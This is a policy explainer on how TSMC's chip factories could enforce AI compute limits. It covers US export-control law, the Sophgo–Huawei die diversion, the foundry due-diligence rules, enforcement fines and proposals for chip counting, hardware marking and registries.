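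The AI talks also depend on the wider US-China relationship. They grew out of trade negotiations, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The topics the two governments have described so far do not include chip output, training caps or TSMC. If they ever do, Taiwan will have reason to worry about more than the limits, because Trump has already discussed Taiwan's weapons with Xi and could include its fabs in the same bargain.

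## Using Taiwan's factories to enforce AI limits on others

The United States already uses TSMC's factories to restrict other countries' AI. Its export rules bar TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Huawei, which designs its own, and for most other Chinese customers. Enforcement of a wider AI limit could also start at these factories, because a government that can direct TSMC can decide who gets the chips and does not have to find them later.

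### Refusing, counting and marking

TSMC knows the design of every chip it makes, how many wafers it produces and which company signed the contract. It can use this knowledge to refuse an order, count the chips or help mark them.

Refusing orders is the cheapest option, but it works only if TSMC knows who will really receive the chips. Counting chips doesn't stop anyone from getting them, but it lets governments see how much new computing power is about to enter the world and compare that with what data centres later declare. Marking a chip lets inspectors identify it long after it has left the factory. During testing, a machine can blow microscopic fuses inside the chip to give it a permanent number or a secret key. Designers such as Nvidia or AMD have to build in the circuits for this, so TSMC cannot do it alone.

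A chip's secret key also lets a trusted server check roughly where the chip is. The server sends a puzzle that only that chip can answer, then times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer proves that the chip is nearby. Samar Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which reviews 20 ways to monitor or restrict computing through hardware, cites an estimate that a few dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

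### How American law reaches a fab in Taiwan

The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, administers several versions of it. A company shipping a chip from a Taiwanese fab works through roughly these steps:

1. It checks whether the chip comes from American technology. The rule covers goods made directly with certain American technology or software, and goods from plants whose essential equipment depends on it. TSMC's fabs use such equipment, which brings them under American jurisdiction, as TelecomLead's *TSMC faces $1 bn+ U.S. penalty over chip linked to Huawei* explains.
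2. It checks how powerful the chip is. BIS scores chips by total processing performance, which is trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The strictest controls begin at a score of 4,800. An Nvidia H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores nearly 16,000.
3. It checks who will receive the chip. Some versions of the rule apply to whole countries, including China. Others apply to companies on BIS's Entity List, and for Huawei they cover far weaker chips too.
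4. If the rule applies, the company needs a licence from BIS. Shipping without one can bring a fine of up to twice the value of the transaction, and BIS can also cut the company off from American goods.

TSMC could easily survive a fine, but it could not make leading-edge chips for long without American tools. The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 and tightened the restrictions in 2020, and TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei that September.

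The rule remains in force for chips, but in November 2026 BIS withdrew a version that covered the weights of advanced AI models, the learned numbers that make a model work, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). House Democrats Gregory Meeks and Zoe Lofgren had urged BIS to use the rule only "as a last resort". They warned that overuse would weaken America's standing with its allies and could eventually push American suppliers out of global supply chains, Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported. Each use of the rule gives foreign manufacturers another reason to look for alternatives to American tools.

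### The Sophgo order

The rule works only if the foundry knows who its real customer is. In October 2024, the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI processor, and found a TSMC die inside. The die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency-mining machines.

TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo after the discovery, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal (2025). Sophgo denied any connection and said it had given TSMC evidence that it had "nothing to do with the Huawei investigation", according to Heise's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*. In November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping certain advanced chips to Chinese customers, mainly AI chips of 7 nm or smaller. In January 2025 BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List.

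Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the RAND Corporation, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million dies of the Sophgo design. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says it cannot guarantee that its chips don't end up in China* gives a smaller figure, enough dies for about a million Ascend 910C processors. Each 910C contains two dies, so three million would make 1.5 million processors. The difference could come from packaging losses, dies that went into the single-die 910B, or a lower estimate of the order. Both estimates come from outside TSMC.

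Huawei kept benefiting from the order after TSMC stopped it. In a letter to the commerce secretary, the House Select Committee on China (2025) said that TechInsights had found TSMC dies in the 910C that October, a year after the first discovery. The committee expected that Huawei would now have to rely on Chinese production, and noted that Huawei's next planned processor, the 910D, used an older node and was less capable. TSMC's refusal did eventually hurt Huawei, but only after Huawei had received a very large stock of dies.

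TSMC might have been able to recognize the design as Huawei's, because it had made the original Ascend 910 for Huawei before 2020 and sees the full layout of every chip it makes. But a layout does not show who owns the design, and a foundry that studied its customers' designs too closely would alarm them. TSMC has since warned investors that its position in the supply chain limits what it can learn about where its chips end up.

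### The rule on foundry customers

BIS responded in January 2025 with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. A foundry must now presume that any logic chip made at 16 or 14 nm or below is a restricted AI chip, unless the designer is on an approved or authorised list or someone trustworthy shows otherwise. As first written, the rule let a fab or an approved packaging company clear a chip by confirming that the finished product had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Packaging companies were well placed to check this because they see how many dies go into the final product, which the fab may not.

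The foundry rule worked alongside another Biden measure, the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences to send advanced chips almost anywhere in the world. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, which left the foundry rule in doubt. A foundry still had to presume that an unknown designer's chip was restricted, but it was no longer clear whether the foundry needed a licence to send that chip to Singapore, for example. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote to BIS asking it to confirm that the foundry rule still applied. He was particularly worried about unpackaged dies, the form in which Huawei's chips had left TSMC.

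Democrats were angrier. The Senate Banking Committee (2026) published a letter from Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, who said the gap recreated the conditions that had let Huawei order potentially millions of chips through a shell company. BIS's guidance of 31 May and 17 June 2026 covered exports of finished AI chips but not foundries. According to the committee, BIS later renamed the June file, whose name had originally contained the abbreviation for the foundry rule. Nobody has shown publicly how many chips, if any, went through the gap.

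BIS closed most of this gap on 19 November 2026, eighteen months after the Diffusion announcement. According to Holland & Knight, its interim rule formally cancels the Diffusion Rule but requires a licence when a foundry or packaging company ships an advanced chip anywhere in the world for a designer that is neither approved nor authorised. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also narrows the ways a foundry can overcome the presumption. Designers in China and several dozen other countries can no longer clear a chip by having a packaging company count its transistors. Companies in Taiwan and in countries that are close partners of the United States can qualify as authorised, but Israeli companies cannot.

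The new rule makes refusal the safe choice for TSMC. Within days the company had paused several shipments to Chinese and other designers while it checked their compliance, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, which relayed a Nikkei Asia report. TSMC has not confirmed this, according to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026). Phones, televisions and cars use chips made on the 16 and 14 nm nodes, which are about ten years old. BIS has reduced the risk of another Sophgo by accepting more delays for harmless customers. It may adjust the rule after the comment period ends on 19 January 2027.

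### The fine that has not come

In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the investigation. The maximum fine is twice the value of the transactions, so a $1 billion fine implies shipments worth at least $500 million, or about $170 for each of three million dies. BIS normally begins such a case with a proposed charging letter that lists the violations and gives the company 30 days to reply. BIS had taken no official action at the time, according to *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* in Tom's Hardware.

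Neither TSMC nor the Commerce Department appears to have announced a fine or settlement since. In a December 2025 letter, the House committee praised the department for "holding TSMC accountable", but the committee may have meant the order to stop shipments. A fine on TSMC of more than $252 million before late February 2026 is very unlikely, because Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) called that month's fine on Applied Materials the second-highest in BIS's history. The highest was Seagate's $300 million, for selling hard drives to Huawei.

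| Company | Supplied | Value of sales | Fine | Fine as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate (2023) | Hard drives to Huawei | Over $1.1 billion | $300 million | About 27% |
| Applied Materials (2026) | Chipmaking tools to SMIC | About $126 million | $252.5 million | 200% |
| Bosch (2026) | Goods and software to Huawei | $72 million | $36 million | 50% |
| TSMC | Dies to Sophgo, later found in Huawei processors | Perhaps $500 million or more | None announced | – |

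American dependence on TSMC might explain why there has been no fine. The report of a possible penalty came out five weeks after TSMC pledged to invest another $100 billion in Arizona and days after Trump announced a 32 percent tariff on Taiwan. The Commerce Department was both investigating the company and pressing it to build American plants, so officials had an opportunity to trade leniency for new plants, though no public evidence shows that they did.

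Ordinary delay is at least as good an explanation. Applied Materials' last violation was in July 2022, more than three and a half years before it settled, according to Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update*. Bosch's sales ended in 2024, and it settled in June 2026 (Morales, 2026, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in 'illicit' sales*). TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo only about 26 months ago. Its case may also be harder to settle because Sophgo, not Huawei, placed the order, and much depends on what TSMC should have suspected.

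Dependence also gives Washington little reason to avoid fining TSMC. A billion-dollar fine would equal slightly more than two days of the company's current revenue and wouldn't reduce any American company's chip supply. Applied Materials is essential to American chipmaking and still paid the maximum fine allowed by law. But BIS suspended the more serious part of the company's punishment, a three-year export ban, on condition that it paid the fine and passed audits. BIS would probably be just as reluctant to cut off TSMC, so dependence weakens the harshest penalty much more than it weakens fines.

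The rest of the American response was firm. The Commerce Department restricted TSMC's Chinese business within weeks, before investigators had established who was to blame, and then rewrote the rules for every foundry. Those measures hurt TSMC's Chinese customers far more than its American ones.

### Taiwan's own list and the H200 detour

Taiwan has begun to use its own law against the same buyers. In June 2025 its trade authorities added Huawei, SMIC and about 600 other organisations to a list of buyers that Taiwanese companies cannot supply with controlled high-technology goods without a permit. TSMC had long since lost Huawei as a direct customer, so the listing probably mattered more to smaller Taiwanese companies that sell materials or services to Chinese chip plants. The listing also lets Taiwanese prosecutors act against an exporter without waiting for the American government, and Taiwan's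 restrictions would stay in place if an American president lifted the American ones.

American policy has already moved towards selling AI chips to China. In December 2025 Trump said that he would let Nvidia sell the H200, an AI processor that American rules had kept out of China, to approved Chinese customers in exchange for 25 percent of the sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security then revised its licensing policy in a rule due for publication on 15 January 2026, according to the House Select Committee on China (2026). The committee warned that a global shortage of memory chips might make it impossible to meet one of the rule's conditions, which protects supply to American buyers.

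*Trump Holds Taiwan's Arms, Taxes Its Chips* (Shalev, 2026) cites a New York Times report that H200s sold to China travel from Taiwanese assembly plants through the United States so that the US government can collect a 25 percent tariff. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains the detour, since customs officers can charge the tariff when the chips enter the country.

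The route could also help enforce a limit, because each chip passes through an American port, where officials could count it, test it or check its serial number under American law and without Taipei's help. But the tariff gives the government a reason to want more chips to pass through. The government would collect $7,500 on each $30,000 chip it let through, and would lose that revenue if it refused the chip.

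### Counting chips at the factory

Officials can estimate how many processors a fab has produced with a simple formula:

finished chips = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per package

Suppose a fab completes 10,000 wafers, each with room for 60 dies, which is about right for the largest dies that today's machines can print. If 70 percent of those 600,000 dies work, the fab has 420,000 working dies, enough for 210,000 processors with two dies each.

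An inspector could take each number from a different record: the number of wafers from the fab, the dies per wafer from the layout, the yield from the testers and the dies per package from the packaging plant. The inspector could also check memory purchases separately. If each processor needs six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the packaging plant should have bought about 1.26 million stacks. A company that wanted to hide chips would have to falsify several sets of records, including some kept by suppliers in South Korea.

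Yield is the easiest number to falsify because it changes from week to week. A fab that reported 65 percent instead of 70 would hide 15,000 processors, enough for more than 900 clusters just large enough to require registration under the draft superintelligence treaty. Inspectors would have to watch the testing or make sure the faulty dies were destroyed.

Even an accurate count would not show who ends up with the chips. TSMC presumably knew how many dies it had made for Sophgo, but was mistaken about who wanted them. The dies also left TSMC unpackaged, so a count of finished processors in Taiwan would have missed them. Inspectors would therefore need to count dies as well as processors, and give more weight to the faster ones.

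Chips can also change hands after they leave the factory. Tom's Hardware reports that investigators suspect the company Megaspeed of diverting $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. At about $31,000 each, that would be roughly 240,000 processors, more than the total output in the example. TSMC would have made them legitimately for Nvidia, so a factory count would have included them all without revealing the diversion.

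A Chinese company can use the chips without owning them by renting computing power from a data centre in Malaysia, whose purchase of the chips is recorded as a lawful sale. The November 2026 rule addresses this by requiring a licence for chips going to any data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million points of total processing performance, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That equals about 760 H100s. The requirement can also apply to chips already installed if the data centre later changes its customers, so BIS is now trying to control how chips are used years after they leave the fab.

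Chips that already exist are another gap in enforcement. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite the research group Epoch AI, which estimates that 20.2 million frontier AI chips exist and has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that owners could be found for many of the rest, which would leave perhaps a million unaccounted for. A million chips is almost five times the size of the batch in the example.

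### What researchers claim for this control point

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" among the few places that make advanced chips and the equipment for them: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Members would sell large quantities of the best chips only to countries that an international AI agency had found to be regulating AI development properly. The agreement builds on existing export controls, which exclude some buyers, but would let a country regain access by accepting inspections.

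The first step would be a registry of chips, which Belfield thinks could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Each buyer and reseller would then be responsible for its chips until it recorded a sale, and inspectors would check random samples. He notes that nuclear controls have to cover 6 to 59 manufacturers for each type of restricted equipment, whereas many steps in chipmaking have only one to three.

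Such a group already exists in outline. According to the Stimson Center, the United States, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had signed the Pax Silica declaration by April 2026, and Taiwan supports it. But the initiative aims to keep chips flowing among partners, and agreeing to withhold them would be a much larger commitment.

The Sophgo case casts doubt on Belfield's further argument that chips are hard to stockpile because they go out of date so fast. Old dies lose value quickly for a company that can buy new ones, but Huawei could not, so the dies were still worth using a year later. His chain of responsibility also has a weakness, since it would have ended with Sophgo, a small company with far less to lose than TSMC.

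Koopmanschap and Barten are most confident about controls that begin at the factory. They judge that tracking new AI chips from there to monitored data centres, as the draft treaty would, is technically sufficient with today's supply chain to prevent any from escaping. If tracking failed, governments could halt production. Finding hidden data centres is harder. Satellites can usually spot one with 10,000 H100s, but 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. More complete tracking of new chips would reduce the need to search for hidden ones, though inspectors would still have to look for chips that existed before tracking began.

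Their judgement covers only technical feasibility and deliberately leaves out law, commerce and sovereignty, which are the main obstacles for TSMC. The company can count its own wafers, but it would have to show the count to a foreign government.

Ansari's ratings give a more mixed picture. They run from methods that governments could use now to speculative ones:

| Method | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
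| Inspecting plants and data centres | Usable now |
| Export controls on chips | Usable now |
| Tracing chips through trade data | Usable now |
| A registry of individual chips | Near-term |
| Checking location by timing replies | Near-term |
| Meters inside the chip that count calculations | Needs research and development |
| Switches that disable a chip without a valid licence | Needs research and development |

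Refusing, counting and simple marks are therefore close to practical, but marks that could enforce a training cap are not. Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to 4 years to develop them, and another 4 years to get them into enough chips. If work had begun in April 2026, when the review came out, the marks would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034.

Ansari warns that this may be too late, because the concentration of chipmaking that all these methods depend on is "not guaranteed to persist". Koopmanschap and Barten, writing three months later, think it is unlikely to disperse in the coming years. Both may be right, since TSMC will probably remain dominant for a long time while making a growing share of its chips outside Taiwan.

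### Where the control breaks down

The United States can apply its laws to TSMC without Taipei's permission, but those laws don't let it send inspectors into a Taiwanese fab. During a worldwide chip shortage in 2021, the Commerce Department asked chipmakers for information about their inventories and customers. TSMC replied but, with the Taiwanese government's support, withheld data about individual customers. A registry would require that kind of data every month.

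Taipei has readily gone along with restrictions on Huawei and SMIC because it also regards China as a threat. It would have less reason to help deny chips to Israel or Malaysia, and it might object if a limit mainly protected American AI companies from competitors. Washington has so far encouraged cooperation by giving Taiwanese chip designers the same treatment under the new foundry rule as designers from its closest allies. Threatening to withdraw that treatment would be more believable than threatening to cut off chipmaking tools, though withdrawing it would also hurt the designers' American customers.

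TSMC's own interests currently favour strict enforcement. It can sell nearly all its advanced capacity to American companies, so it loses very little by turning away a doubtful customer. If demand for AI fell and its fabs had unused capacity, TSMC would have a reason to accept customers it did not know well, and the staff who check orders would be in conflict with the staff who sell. Critics already think the checks are too weak. In June, Nellis (2026) quoted a complaint that controls "offer no meaningful protection" if buyers can avoid them by ordering from the leading foundry.

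Rules applied at TSMC can't limit what Chinese fabs make. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated that SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below would be 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If a tenth of the 2026 capacity went to AI chips, that would be 72,000 wafers over the year. At 60 dies per wafer and a 40 percent yield, they would provide about 1.7 million working dies, enough for 864,000 processors with two dies each. The processors would be slower than TSMC's, but SMIC would have made more than half as many dies as Heim thinks Huawei got through Sophgo.

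Hua Hong, another Chinese foundry, is reportedly in line to take over some of Huawei's AI chip orders from SMIC, according to a policy brief by the Washington think tank FDD (2026). China's output still depends on imported tools and memory, which gives the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea more influence over it than Taiwan has. The 910C that TechInsights examined contained memory from Samsung and SK Hynix as well as dies from TSMC. But controls on tools can also be evaded. Applied Materials sent partly built machines from Massachusetts to South Korea, finished them there and shipped them to SMIC.

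Frequent changes in American policy also give Taiwan less reason to help enforce a limit on AI. In less than two years, the United States has tightened, loosened and again tightened its rules on chip sales, but a limit on AI would have to last for many years to be worth the trouble. If Taiwan's government opened TSMC's records to enforce one, it would anger customers and possibly Beijing, and the next American president could then allow the forbidden chips to be sold.

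Moving fabs to Arizona solves some of these problems. BIS officials can inspect an American plant under American law, and a blockade of Taiwan would not stop the inspections or the plant's production. But two governments would then have to combine their counts. If three in ten of the wafers in the earlier example came from Arizona, a count only in Taiwan would miss 63,000 of the 210,000 processors. Many dies made in Arizona also cross the Pacific for packaging, so inspectors could count the same chip twice, or miss it if each side assumed the other had recorded it.

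The division of chipmaking between Taiwan and the United States matters more if the limit also applies to American developers. While nearly all the fabs are in Taiwan, its government can in principle see how many chips American companies receive, and could refuse to supply more than the limit allows. Only the United States has authority over fabs in Arizona. If production moved there, China and other countries would have to trust the United States to report on its own companies, or insist on inspecting the fabs themselves.
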